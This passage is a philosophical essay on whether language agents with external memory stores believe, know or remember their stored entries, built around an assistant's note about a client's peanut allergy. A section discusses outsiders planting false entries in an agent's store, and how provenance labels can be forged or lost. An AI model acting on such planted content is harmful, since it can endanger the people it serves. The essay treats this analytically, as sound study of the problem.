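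An assistant whose scaffold silently adds notes to its input is rather like Truetemp. A developer could fix that by adding a line to the instructions saying that the text comes from a reliable database, but it is hard to believe that one line could turn a million unknown pages into known ones. Carter and Kallestrup also raise a problem about how to establish that the source is reliable. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*, Otto can't use his notebook to show that the notebook is reliable, and his memory is too poor to do it. An assistant would have the same problem if its only evidence that its store is accurate were a note in the store.

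Requiring past acceptance would distinguish the peanut note, which the assistant wrote, from the archive, which it didn't. Ludwig objects with a version of Laura who also edits Wikipedia in bulk. She has updated the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara, and she doesn't remember which articles she has changed. If past acceptance were necessary, she would know one figure and not the other, although she looks both up in the same way. He argues that supporters of extended minds can't let this difference in history decide what she knows, because their case depends on what information does for a person now. The origin of an entry may matter to the assistant in other ways, but a plain similarity search treats a note the assistant wrote the same as an imported page with the same words.

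Routine use can apply to a whole resource or to each item in it. Pedersen and Bjerring apply it to the whole resource, because Otto's notebook surely contains entries that he will never read again. The entire archive would then qualify once the assistant used it every day. If each item had to be in regular use, the freezer page and the peanut note would not qualify, but most of what people remember wouldn't either.

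A better test is whether the agent gets the information when it is relevant. Oddly, this test admits most of the trivia that made the explosion look absurd, but excludes Ortiz's allergy, which could put Ortiz in hospital. A politician's birth date is rarely relevant unless someone asks for it, and then a search will find it. An allergy is relevant to lunch orders, birthday cakes and flight bookings, but most of these requests don't mention it, so they may not prompt a search for it.

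Åsa Wikforss proposes a stricter condition, which Pedersen and Bjerring also discuss. She requires stored information to respond to evidence and to interact directly with the person's other beliefs and desires. When a schoolgirl who believes that all birds can fly learns that ostriches can't, she gives up the general belief, whereas Otto would have to correct his notebook by hand.

Pedersen and Bjerring reply with an imaginary brain implant. When its owner learns that Jimi Hendrix was born on November 27 and not September 18, the implant corrects the date and changes his star sign from Virgo to Sagittarius. It could meet Wikforss's condition and still hold a vast number of facts, so they conclude that her condition prevents the explosion only until such devices exist. Their reply is fair in principle, but for current agents her condition is the most useful of these limits. BeliefMem, for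 example, corrects a fact but not the conclusions drawn from it, and an archive that nobody edits doesn't respond to evidence at all. But the condition would probably also rule out the peanut note in many systems.

### Google-knowing and understanding

The philosopher Michael Lynch accepts that looking things up can give people knowledge, but only a limited kind, which he calls Google-knowing. Lynch (2014), in *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding*, imagines a smartphone small enough to connect to the brain, and asks whether knowing is something people do or something they can outsource to instruments. In an interview with the German broadcaster DW, he said that devices supply "discrete packets" of facts without explaining how or why. A historian, by contrast, also sees how the facts fit together.

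This makes the explosion easier to accept. Katalin Farkas, another critic of extended belief, imagines Lotte, who downloads a 37-volume history of Europe and looks up the answer whenever she is asked about England. On Lynch's view, Lotte could have many facts about English history without being an expert on it.

The office assistant has the opposite problem. Its model can explain how allergic reactions work and list dishes that contain peanuts, probably in more detail than Dana could, but it lacks one discrete piece of information when it orders lunch.

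### What justifies a belief that is merely stored?

Many philosophers think that knowledge requires justification, and it isn't obvious what justifies a belief when the person who holds it isn't thinking about it. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, discusses Alvin Goldman's example of Ichabod, who formed a belief on excellent evidence ten years ago. Ichabod still holds the belief, but he has forgotten the evidence and is now thinking about something else. An assistant with a stored note about a peanut allergy, but no record of who mentioned it, is in much the same position.

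Externalists, who think that facts outside a person's mind can help justify a belief, can easily answer that Ichabod's memory preserves the justification along with the belief, or that his memory is reliable enough to justify the beliefs it keeps. Internalists think that only a person's mental life can justify a belief, and Ichabod's mental life at noon seems to contain nothing relevant.

Frise replies that the answer depends on what a belief is. If a standing belief requires a stored representation, he argues, people have no standing beliefs to justify, because the representation doesn't last. Memory keeps only part of the information it takes in, changes it in storage and partly rebuilds it at recall. If a belief is a set of dispositions, dispositions can also justify it. Whenever Ichabod thinks about the matter, a recollection, a feeling of familiarity or something similar gives him a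 reason to agree, and he is disposed to have that reason even at noon.

Frise's argument about changing representations doesn't apply to an agent whose store returns sentences word for word. In this respect, the case for stored representations is stronger for such an agent than for a person. But Frise also argues that nothing in storage marks a representation as believed rather than imagined, and that the mind has to work this out at recall. This argument does apply to the agent, because the model determines how to treat a note only when it reads it.

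For anyone who accepts that there are no stored beliefs, Frise offers a substitute called D-belief. Roughly, a person D-believes something if she

- is disposed to believe it;
- is disposed to believe that she believed it before;
- isn't disposed to think that her latest attitude to it was something other than belief.

The definition excludes another of Goldman's examples, a train passenger who has just woken from a nap and hasn't opened his eyes. If he opened them, he would form many beliefs about the landscape, but he wouldn't think he had held those beliefs before.

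This seems to separate the peanut note from the archive, but only because of the note's heading. When the assistant reads "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts" under the heading "Your notes, March", it may well say that it already believed this. It has no inclination to say so when it reads about the freezer's warranty. If a developer labelled the archive "Things you have learned", the assistant might D-believe a million pages, and if the scaffold stopped printing the heading above the peanut note, the assistant might lose that D-belief. People can also be wrong about what they used to believe, but someone else can't normally change those past beliefs by adding a caption.

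Frise (2016), in *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, objects to the view that believing something is itself a reason to go on believing it. In his example, a demon creates a man named Vic at noon with all the stored beliefs of an ordinary man. Vic seems as justified as the ordinary man, yet he believed nothing before noon. A developer can do something similar by copying a store into a new assistant. The copied notes would be as accurate as the originals, which suggests that the accuracy of a store matters more to justification than how long an agent has had it.

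### Knowing who or what has the answer

People relied on others to know things for them long before search engines. Seneca describes a rich Roman, Calvisius Sabinus, who bought slaves to memorise poetry for him, one for Homer and another for Hesiod. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* treats him as a warning, because he thought owning the slaves entitled him to credit for their recitations. But he presumably did know where to find a line of Homer, because he knew which slave to ask.

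Knowing where to find a fact is central to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of transactive memory, which he set out in *Transactive Memory* (1987). Couples, families and teams can remember more than any one member because they share the work. Each member has a rough directory of who knows about what, and uses it to decide whom to ask. The group also has habits for allocating new information, so news about the car goes to the person who looks after the car. In a later experiment, Wegner, Erber and Raymond found that dating couples remembered more together than pairs of strangers did, except when the experimenters assigned each partner topics to remember. The assignments seem to have interfered with the directories the couples already had.

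Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, argues that an individual can possess collective knowledge by standing in the right relation to it. A doctor who knows which colleague to call for a fact might possess it in this sense, but she couldn't use it until the colleague told her.

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner applied the theory to computers in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who expected the computer to erase it remembered more than those who expected the computer to save it. In another, people remembered the folder where the computer had put a statement more often than the statement itself. In a further experiment, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after difficult questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

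The colour-naming result did not replicate when Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. The result about erasing has more support. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well, but only if they have reason to think the saving is reliable. The folder experiment is the most relevant to knowing where a fact is, but the 2018 project didn't test it.

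A vector index is a poor match for Wegner's directory. It can find the peanut note given a suitable cue, but the model can't consult it beforehand to learn what subjects the store covers. A list of file names is much closer, because the model can read "diets.md" and learn where to look without learning what the file contains. Agents that sort new notes into topic files also have a simple version of allocation. The main difference is that each partner in a couple has a directory of what the other knows, whereas a store has no record of what the model knows and can't pass a question back to it.

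### Agents with and without an index

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, measured how much such a directory helps. An agent had to find the value that went with a given key in a store with ten items to a page, and it could see a page only by asking for it. If the pages are in random order and there are N of them, the expected number of reads is

(N + 1) / 2

With an index of several levels, in which each index page points to b others, the agent needs at most

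⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million pages and an index with 100 entries to a page, that is 4 reads instead of about 500,000.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a partial repeat on the much newer GPT-5.4. The items were random numbers paired with random letters, so that the models could not answer from their training. The table gives the results for 500 items on 50 pages.

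| Arrangement of the store | GPT-4o-mini, median pages read | GPT-4o-mini, accuracy | GPT-5.4, median pages read | GPT-5.4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, no index | 21 | 94% | not reported | not reported |
| Sorted, no index | 21 | 97% | 5 | 100% |
| Sorted, with an index | 1 | 94% | 1 | 100% |
| Sorted, with a scrambled index | 15.5 | 58% | not reported | not reported |

In the sorted store, an agent could open the middle page, see which half must contain the key, and repeat the process on that half. GPT-5.4 did this almost perfectly, while GPT-4o-mini lost track and read as many pages as it did in the unsorted store. An index therefore helps less when a model can work out where a fact must be, although GPT-5.4 still needed five times as many reads without one.

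With the scrambled index, every item was still in the store and every page was still readable, but agents were much less accurate than they were with no index. They also read fewer pages, so some may have given up early. Beliefs about where to find a fact can be false, and in this experiment false ones reduced accuracy more than having none.

### Knowing when to search

Mainen then replaced the random items with one-sentence encyclopedia facts about topics that were very probably in GPT-4o-mini's training data. With 200 items and a two-level index, accuracy was only 27%. In most runs the agent never opened a page containing facts and kept producing plausible answers from its weights. Twenty-two of 30 runs used up their 100,000-token limit.

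Mainen's conclusion that familiar content makes a model more likely to skip the store is plausible, but the claim that familiarity alone caused the failure is too strong. With an ordinary one-level index, the same model scored 100% on 200 encyclopedia items and 90% on 500, so the failure required both familiar content and a more complicated search. The encyclopedia's keys were also words in alphabetical order, which may be harder to navigate than numbers. Familiarity also can't just mean that the model could guess the answer, because in another test every item's value was the same as its number, and the model still opened the right page every time. No results were reported for GPT-5.4 on encyclopedia items, so it is unclear whether newer models have the same trouble.

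The paper recommends that language models build an index and ordinary code follow it. This would probably make retrieval more reliable, but it would move the knowledge of where things are from the model to the scaffold. The model would then be less like the temporary worker and more like someone who gets pages from a clerk.

A model that runs its own searches has to judge when its weights aren't enough. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), trained models to estimate the chance that they knew the answer to a question. The estimates were informative, though less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task, and rose when the context window contained relevant text. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), found that retrieval helped most with obscure subjects and could make answers about popular ones worse, so searching only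 for obscure subjects worked better than searching every time. The models in both studies are old, but the results suggest that a model can have some sense of the gaps in its knowledge.

That sense would be of limited use with the satay order. Both studies gave the models questions, which, unlike a lunch order, make clear what information is missing.

The earlier figures show what a check would have been worth. With a 1% chance of an allergy, ordering satay without checking was worth 6.9 on average. If the assistant could first find out for certain, it would order satay, worth 10, 99 times in 100 and noodles, worth 6, once:

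0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 = 9.96

The check would therefore be worth 3.06, almost a third as much as a good lunch, and a search takes very little effort. So it was reasonable to choose satay over noodles, but unreasonable to order without searching first.

To see that, the assistant would have to consider that Ortiz might have an allergy and that its store might mention it. A line that is always in its context window, such as "Clients' dietary needs: diets.md", could prompt both thoughts. The assistant still wouldn't know about the peanut allergy, but it would have a reason to look before ordering lunch.

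## Does it matter who wrote the entry?

Suppose the assistant does search its store before it orders lunch, and finds the line "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts". The assistant may have written that line in March, after Ortiz mentioned his allergy. A developer may have loaded it with the rest of a client handbook, or someone outside the company may have added it without permission. Outsiders have planted entries in agents' stores, and Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists "behavior redirected by adversarial content" among the recurring failures of deployed agents.

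A model can't distinguish a note it wrote from an identically worded note by someone else. Writing the note leaves no trace in its weights, and if the task, observation and retrieved text are the same, who wrote the text doesn't change the probability of any reply.

A longer note gives the model more evidence about who wrote it, such as the note's style. But style is weak evidence here, because every copy of the model writes in much the same way. A model could correctly recognise a note as typical of its writing and wrongly conclude that it wrote this one. A test of how well a model recognises its own notes therefore needs to include notes by another copy of the same model, as well as notes by people.

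The origin of an entry could matter even if the model can't detect it, just as a perfect forgery isn't money even if a shopkeeper can't tell it from a real banknote.

### Did the agent ever accept it?

Past endorsement is the one condition Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook that concerns authorship. It requires that Otto once consciously accepted the information and that the information is in the notebook because he did. The assistant's own note seems to meet this condition, but the handbook line and the planted line do not, because the assistant had no part in putting them in the store.

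Clark and Chalmers hesitated over this condition because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, perhaps through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Piredda and Di Francesco (2020), in *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, add that it would be arbitrary to require conscious acceptance for beliefs in a notebook but not for beliefs in the head. They also report Rupert's objection that conscious acceptance happens inside the head, so the condition restores the special status of the head that the extended mind thesis was supposed to remove.

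Clark and Chalmers also suggest that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs. This fits badly with the condition, because a secretary presumably files many things that the employer has never looked at.

Dropping the condition also causes a problem. According to Piredda and Di Francesco, Clark thought in 2008 that it looked too strong, but that without it people would have far too many beliefs, as in the case of Laura and her phone. Piredda and Di Francesco would replace it with a test of transparent access, roughly whether someone can use the information without treating its source as something to consult. This test wouldn't exclude the planted line, because the model uses it as smoothly as its own note.

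The condition is also hard to apply to an agent. If acceptance has to be conscious, an assistant without consciousness has never accepted anything. A weaker version would require only that the model had the information in its context window, treated it as true and saved it for that reason. A note from an earlier session meets this version if the agent is the whole system that has been running since March, but if each session is a separate agent, a different agent accepted the note. A note written by an older model raises the same issue, and the newer model might have judged the evidence differently.

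Automatic summarisers are a harder case. With a system such as Mem0, a developer can extract facts in a separate step from the assistant's replies. Suppose a colleague types "Keep Ortiz away from the peanuts, he'll finish the bowl", and the summariser stores "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts". The assistant had the conversation in its window and may have understood the joke, but it did not accept the stored sentence, just as Otto does not accept what a nurse writes in his notebook while he is chatting to her. A strict condition would therefore exclude many entries that such systems routinely save, including accurate ones.

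Once the assistant has retrieved the planted line and acted on it, the line meets the first half of the condition, because the assistant has accepted the information in the past. It still fails the second half, because that acceptance isn't why the line is in the store. If the first half were enough, an outsider's sentence would become one of the assistant's beliefs the first time the assistant acted on it.

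### Implanted beliefs

Suppose Dana had never heard about the allergy, but while she slept, a surgeon altered her brain to be just as it would have been if Ortiz had told her. The next day she orders him noodles, warns the caterer and is alarmed when he reaches for a satay stick. She can't say how she learned about the allergy, but people often can't. It would be strange to deny that she believes he has it. Functionalists can explain why, since her new state plays the usual role of a belief.

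The same reasoning applies to notebooks. Clark and Chalmers give no firm answer on whether Otto believes what someone else has added to his notebook by tampering with it. But they hold that Twin Otto, who wrote "51st Street" by mistake, believes the museum is there. If a prankster had written it instead, Twin Otto would have walked to the same street, and his walk would have had the same explanation. By this argument, the planted line about Ortiz is a belief to whatever degree the assistant's own note would be. That degree may be low, since neither reliably reaches the model when someone orders lunch.

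Some philosophers think a mind needs the right history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy would talk just as he did, but Davidson denied that it would have thoughts, because its words would have no history of use. This requirement does little to exclude the planted line, because the words "allergic" and "peanuts" have an ordinary history in English, whoever typed them, and the model learned to use them from English text.

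To exclude a line planted in the store from an agent's beliefs, a theory would need a rule about how the agent acquires each belief, such as by observing, reasoning or accepting what someone tells it. The rule can't simply require an honest source, because people who fall for a lie believe it. A defender of the rule can reply that these people heard the lie and accepted it, whereas the planted line entered the store without going through the model.

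That is true only until the first retrieval. When the model reads the line and acts on it, it accepts the line much as people accept lies. So the rule matters mainly while the line is unread. During those weeks, the assistant's own note could be a standing belief, since the assistant accepted the information in March. The assistant would have only a disposition to believe the planted line, like someone who hasn't yet opened a liar's letter.

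This position is coherent and fits what people would say about the letter. It fits Dana's case less well, because she seems to believe in the allergy as soon as the surgeon has finished, before she has thought about Ortiz. The defender could insist that she acquires the belief only when she first uses it. But then two women with identical brains, who would do and say the same things all day, would have different beliefs in the morning, and we could predict nothing from the difference. Clark and Chalmers mention a compromise in a footnote, which is to let history count as long as present features count for more. That seems about right for belief. The case for counting history is much stronger when the question is whether the assistant has good reason to rely on the entry.

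### Recalling a belief or reading a diary

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* is a well-known defence of the idea that memory keeps beliefs without helping to justify them. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge claims that when memory sustains a belief in deductive reasoning, the belief's justification doesn't depend on how reliable memory is. Memory just keeps the belief available for other thinking. On this view, what justified the real Dana's belief when she heard about the allergy in March still justifies it in June. Burge makes a similar claim about the psychological processes behind verbal communication.

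The rival view is that memory works like a diary. On this view, people who seem to remember something first learn that they seem to remember it, and then need grounds for trusting their memory, as they would for trusting a witness. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett traces this view from Descartes to recent philosophers such as Roderick Chisholm and John Pollock, and rejects it.

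Barnett imagines a detective who concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without going over the clues again. The detective's reasons for believing it are still the clues, while the chief's reason is that the detective told him. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Barnett thinks he is now in the chief's position, because reading the diary is receiving testimony, even though he wrote it himself, and differs from ordinary remembering.

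Sorgiovanni, in *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On what he calls the testimony model, memory presents a claim that the person must then accept or reject. He prefers the judgment model, on which remembering something normally is believing it, because memory keeps the person's commitment to its truth along with the content. He allows exceptions, such as someone who correctly recalls that the Pacific is the largest ocean but distrusts her memory too much to believe it.

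Sorgiovanni's argument concerns a pupil who believes that sound travels at 343 metres per second because a physics teacher said so. Later the pupil recalls the figure without thinking of the teacher, though she hasn't forgotten the lesson. If the testimony model were right, her reason for the belief would now be that the figure had come to mind. Sorgiovanni objects that a rational person's main reason should be whatever she reasonably takes to be her strongest evidence, and the teacher's word is better evidence than the fact that she recalls the figure. Otherwise people could improve their evidence for a claim just by remembering it.

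An agent reading its own March note looks much more like the detective with his diary than like the pupil. It doesn't recall writing the note, and it can reject what it reads. Sorgiovanni thinks the testimony model is wrong about people, but it describes this case fairly well. If someone asks Dana in June why she thinks Ortiz is allergic, she can say "He told me." The assistant can truthfully say only "It's in my notes", unless the note records who said it.

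Barnett allows that Otto's notebook may differ from the detective's diary, because the diary was long lost and Otto uses his notebook all day. He doubts that the notebook works like memory, but accepts that if it is part of Otto's mind, it preserves his reasons as well as his beliefs. In his version of the story, Otto writes down the museum's address and the name of the person who gave it to him, and later looks up only the address. That person's word can still be Otto's reason for believing it. Similarly, if the assistant's store contained "Ortiz, by phone, 3 March" next to the peanut note, Ortiz's word could remain the assistant's reason even when the search returned only the sentence about peanuts. If the store kept only that sentence, the assistant would be like Ichabod, who forgot his evidence, and Barnett sets such cases aside as harder.

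### Whose reasons support the entry?

Suppose the developer copied the handbook line from a medical form. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, defends the view that testimony can preserve reasons, so that someone who accepts what a speaker says can believe it for the speaker's own reasons. If so, the assistant's belief might rest on a form it has never seen. Barnett disagrees because he thinks only a listener's own reasons for trusting the speaker can justify the listener's belief.

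The table applies these views to the three versions of the entry. The last row extends Barnett's point about Otto to entries the agent never accepted, which he doesn't discuss.

| View | The assistant's own note rests on | The handbook line rests on | The planted line rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony preserves reasons, as memory does | Ortiz's word | The medical form | Nothing |
| Barnett, with the store outside the agent's mind | Grounds for trusting the store | Grounds for trusting the store | Grounds for trusting the store |
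| Barnett, with the store inside the agent's mind | Ortiz's word, if the store kept it | No reason of the assistant's own | No reason of the assistant's own |

Oddly, who wrote the entry matters less to justification if the store is an external record than if it is the agent's memory. In the first case, the assistant is equally justified in believing all three versions, as long as it can't tell them apart.

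Barnett has an argument for treating such entries alike. Suppose the store also contains "Chen is allergic to shellfish", which the assistant guessed after Chen left some prawns on his plate. The assistant reads that note and the one about Ortiz together, with no record of the grounds for either. Call the claim about Ortiz *p* and the claim about Chen *q*. Let B stand for believing, W for withholding belief and O for "the assistant ought to". If the original grounds decided what was justified, then

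O(B*p*) and O(not B*q*)

Anyone who considers a claim must either believe it or withhold belief, so the assistant ought to withhold belief about Chen. Putting the two duties together gives

O(B*p* and W*q*)

But the assistant would then trust one note and doubt the other without any reason to favour either, which is irrational. Barnett concludes that the two beliefs are equally justified, so either both are justified or neither is.

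Reliabilists can resist this, because they think a source's actual reliability affects justification even if the reader can't see it. They can simply say that the guess about Chen came from a worse process. But a developer can't ask the assistant to trust only the well-founded notes if it can't tell which those are. Barnett's standard is more useful for deciding how an agent should treat its store.

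### What a label of origin changes

A label such as "Source: client handbook" or "Source: Ortiz, by phone" changes the text the model receives, so it can change what the model does, depending on training and instructions. In Barnett's terms, a label can give the assistant a reason to trust the note about Ortiz more than the guess about Chen, and then the argument for treating them alike no longer applies.

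How much the label ought to matter depends on what is at stake. With the earlier values for satay (10, or −300 if Ortiz has the allergy) and noodles (6), and with P as the chance of an allergy, satay is the better choice only when

10(1 − P) − 300P > 6

which means that P has to be below about 1.3%. So the peanut line should change the order even if the assistant suspects that someone planted it and thinks there is only a 10% chance that it's true. A line reading "Ortiz is no longer allergic to peanuts" is another matter. To order satay on the strength of that, the assistant would have to be almost 99% sure of it. Origin matters most for entries that would make the agent less careful.

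Labels can be forged or lost. If the label is part of the entry, whoever wrote the entry could have written the label too, so "Ortiz told me this" is no better evidence than the sentence it accompanies. It's safer for the scaffold to record who wrote each entry in a place the writer can't edit. Labels also tend to get lost when a system merges or rewrites notes. If the assistant infers "Ortiz should not have satay" from the planted line and saves it as a new note, a label naming the assistant as the author would be accurate but misleading. The Smallville agents' reflections avoid part of this problem by keeping pointers to the records behind them.

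### Belief, justification and blame

The assistant could believe the planted line even if it isn't responsible for it. Dana isn't responsible for what the surgeon did, but she still believes that Ortiz is allergic.

A person can also be to blame for a belief and still be justified in holding it. Barnett rejects the suggestion that a belief is justified if the person isn't to blame for it. The suggestion would explain why a bad guess in one's own diary seems worse than a bad tip from a stranger, since the diarist has only himself to blame. But a diarist who has forgotten everything, and finds one well-founded entry and one careless one, has no more reason to doubt the careless one. In the assistant's case, the fault lay in saving a guess about Chen as a fact. Believing the note months later, with no sign that it was a guess, may be perfectly reasonable.

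A belief can also be justified without being knowledge. Barnett grants that a source's grounds affect whether the listener knows something, though he denies that they affect whether the listener is justified. If the outsider made up the peanut allergy and Ortiz happened to have one, an assistant with good grounds for trusting its store would have a justified true belief, but it wouldn't know about the allergy.

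Who is responsible for a mistaken entry often depends on who could have prevented the mistake. If the developer copied the wrong client's form into the handbook, the developer is the obvious person to blame. The outsider is to blame for the planted line, perhaps along with whoever left the store open to strangers. The assistant might share the blame if it had been warned about tampering and relied on the line anyway. The assistant wrote the guess about Chen, but if a language agent can't be at fault for anything, responsibility passes to the people who let it save guesses and facts in the same form.

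## Does an agent that retrieves a record remember?

In June someone asks the office assistant about Ortiz's diet, the search returns the note from March, and the assistant answers "peanuts". Its developers would probably say it remembered. That differs from saying it believed all along that Ortiz was allergic to peanuts, because people can remember things without believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives an example from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, in which a painter paints what he takes to be an imaginary scene, but it exactly matches one he saw as a child. He seems to remember the scene, although he doesn't believe he ever saw it.

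### Facts, events and skills

Psychologists usually distinguish semantic memory, which is memory for facts, from episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own past, and procedural memory, which is memory for skills such as riding a bicycle. Semantic and episodic memories can be about the same event. If a woman knows that she visited the CN Tower as a child only because her parents told her, her memory of the visit is semantic. Sharpe (1968) makes a related point in *Factual memory*. Sharpe remembers that John Stuart Mill was present at Bertrand Russell's christening, but doesn't remember the christening, because Sharpe wasn't there.

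Developers have borrowed these terms for parts of a store. They tend to call extracted facts semantic memory, session logs episodic memory, and saved instructions procedural memory. The last label fits worst, because people can remember how to do something without being able, even in principle, to bring the relevant information to mind, whereas a model can't use a file on how to place lunch orders until it reads it. Most of an agent's skills, such as writing a polite email, are in the model's weights. A saved script that the scaffold runs directly is closer to a skill, since the model doesn't have to read it first.

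To compare the other two kinds, suppose the scaffold saves a log of every session as well as the short notes. In the log for 3 March, a colleague named Lee is planning a lunch with Ortiz. The assistant suggests satay, Lee replies that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts, and they settle on noodles. In June, Lee asks what happened in that session. The search returns the log, and the assistant gives an accurate account. It may have remembered a fact (the allergy), an event (the planning session), both or neither.

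### Knowing now because one knew before

In a lecture reprinted as *A definition of factual memory* (1983), the philosopher Norman Malcolm defined remembering a fact as knowing it now because one knew it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* classes this with the epistemic theories of memory, which all treat remembering as a kind of knowing. The weaker theories require only present knowledge, while the stronger ones also require that the person knew the fact earlier and that this earlier knowledge explains the present knowledge.

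If the assistant can know anything, it seems to meet Malcolm's definition for the allergy. It knew about the allergy in March, when Lee's message was in its context window, it saved a note because it knew, and it knows in June because of the note. The line that a developer copied from the client handbook is different. The first time the assistant retrieves that line, it is learning about the allergy. The second time, it has known about the allergy before, but the line would be in the store even if the assistant had never read it, so its earlier knowledge isn't why it knows now.

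If "because" means only that the person wouldn't know now if he hadn't known before, the definition includes too much. It covers a man who writes a fact on a slip of paper, forgets it completely, and finds the slip in a coat years later. Most people would say that he found out again. This reading also excludes too much. If Ortiz had mentioned his allergy to Dana again in May, she would know about it in June whether or not she had known in March, but she could still remember it from March.

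Other critics, including Saunders (1965) in *Professor Malcolm's definition of 'factual memory'*, reject Malcolm's requirement of present knowledge. *Remembering without knowing* (1975) offers four counterexamples and proposes that a person remembers something if the thought of it comes from memory and is true. *Remembering Entails Knowing* defends the requirement. Suppose someone wrongly warns the assistant that an outsider has rewritten its notes. The peanut note is still genuine and true, but the assistant no longer has good reason to trust it, so it arguably no longer knows about the allergy. Malcolm would then have to deny that it remembers the allergy. Under the 1975 proposal it could still remember, provided that a thought it gets from reading a note counts as coming from memory, which is the point in dispute.

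People also say they remember things that they partly worked out later. *Malcolm on impure memory* (Stiffler, 1980) discusses a man who claims to remember that his childhood home faced west, though as a child he noticed only that it faced the setting sun. Malcolm calls this "impure" memory because the claim combines a memory with something the man learned later. If the assistant learned about the allergy in March and about satay sauce in May, its claim to remember that Ortiz can't eat satay would also be impure. A person can usually separate the two parts if asked, but an assistant can't if its store has merged them into one sentence.

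Deutscher raised a more basic problem for epistemic theories. It is hard to explain what it means to retain knowledge for three months except by saying that the original learning left something behind, which later helped produce the answer. He and Martin had already built a theory of memory on this kind of causal explanation.

### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

Martin and Deutscher published their theory in 1966 in an article called *Remembering*. As Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set it out, a person remembers something when three conditions hold:

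1. The person now represents the past thing, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. If the thing was public, like a car accident, the person observed it. If it was private, like an itch, it was the person's own.
3. The person's experience of the thing was operative in producing a state in the person, or a series of states, which was finally operative in producing the present representation.

One thing can cause another even if, without it, something else would have had the same effect. So Dana still remembers the allergy from March if her answer came from what she learned then, even if what Ortiz said in May would have led her to the same answer.

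The log easily meets the first condition, and the assistant's account of the session may be more accurate than Lee's. The assistant took part in the conversation, so it also seems to meet the second condition, unless observing something requires consciousness. A log planted by an outsider or copied from another company's assistant would fail this condition. The third condition is harder to apply. The conversation caused the scaffold to write the log, and the log helped produce the account, but the log may not be a state "in" the assistant.

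Martin and Deutscher considered the rule that the chain of causes must stay inside the person's body, and rejected it for two reasons. A student who can't remember a chemical formula might burn it into his palm with a hot needle and feel the marks during the exam. The chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he wrote on his palm, not what he read in the book. They also imagined creatures who can remember nothing without a metal box that a factory makes for each of them at birth. While connected to the box, the creatures remember as we do, without asking it questions, so remembering can depend on something outside the body.

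Martin and Deutscher wanted to count prompted recall as remembering, because people often need a hint, but to exclude relearning. In their example, Kent has an accident, tells Gray about it, and then loses all memory of it in a second accident. Gray later tells him the story, and Kent can now describe the first accident. His experience helped cause this description, through Gray, but he isn't remembering. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, explain that prompting differs from relearning because a state that the original experience left in the person is also active, not because the other person supplies less. Martin and Deutscher call this state a memory trace.

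### Is reading one's own log like hearing the story again?

If the agent is the model alone, reading the log is a clear case of relearning. The March session did not change the weights, so the model has no trace of it for the log to prompt. The model is in Kent's position, and the log is in Gray's.

If the agent is the whole system, Lee's question is only a prompt. It mentions a lunch in March, and the system supplies the satay, the allergy and the noodles from a record that the session left inside it. But counting the store as part of the agent is not enough to show that the agent remembers. The student's palm is also part of him, and the exam question doesn't contain the formula, yet Martin and Deutscher deny that he remembers the book. The log also has to work like the metal box, as a means of remembering, and not like the palm, as something to consult. An assistant with a search tool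 consults its store by querying it. Automatic retrieval is closer to the box, although the model still has to interpret a page of text.

The log seems more like the palm, mainly because the model recalls nothing further after reading it. Deutscher later described a version of the story in which Kent is remembering, because the past starts to come back to him as he relates what Gray has told him, and he feels on the verge of recalling much more. Dana, reading an old diary entry, might likewise recall that Lee was eating an apple. The model can only infer or guess details of the session that aren't in the retrieved text. A developer could confirm this by deleting half the log and asking for the missing details. A copy of the model that had no part in the session should do exactly as well.

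Repeated searches are a partial exception. Sutton and Windhorst quote an elderly couple trying to recall a show they saw on their honeymoon some 50 years earlier. Neither has the whole memory, but she remembers that John Hanson was in it, which prompts him to say "Desert Song", and she confirms it. An assistant might similarly find in the March log that Lee booked "the usual place", search for that phrase, and find the restaurant's name in a log from January. One record leads the assistant to another, and the full account comes from the system rather than from any single entry. On a causal theory, this is probably the best case for saying that an agent remembers an event.

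Martin and Deutscher also required a trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. They meant roughly that it must have at least as many features as the details the person can accurately relate. A full log easily meets this requirement. If the store keeps only "Ortiz is allergic to peanuts", that sentence could help the assistant remember the allergy but not the conversation about noodles. Michaelian and Robins drop this requirement from the theory and keep two others, that each trace be a distinct state and have distinct content.

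A separate file for each session meets both requirements more clearly than anything known in the brain. Critics of the causal theory point out that several past experiences can shape a single human memory trace, as Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* reports. That makes it hard to say which of them a person is remembering. An agent would have the same problem if its store merged its notes on the March lunch with those on a lunch in May.

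### Remembering as reliable imagining

Human memory can add to or change what a person saw. People who have seen part of a scene often remember things that were outside their field of view. Sutton and Windhorst imagine a witness to a car crash in poor light who remembers a green car as blue. After someone she trusts tells her it was green, she comes to remember it as green. The corrected memory is more accurate than the one she formed from the crash itself, but it doesn't count as remembering on Martin and Deutscher's conditions because its content didn't come from the crash.

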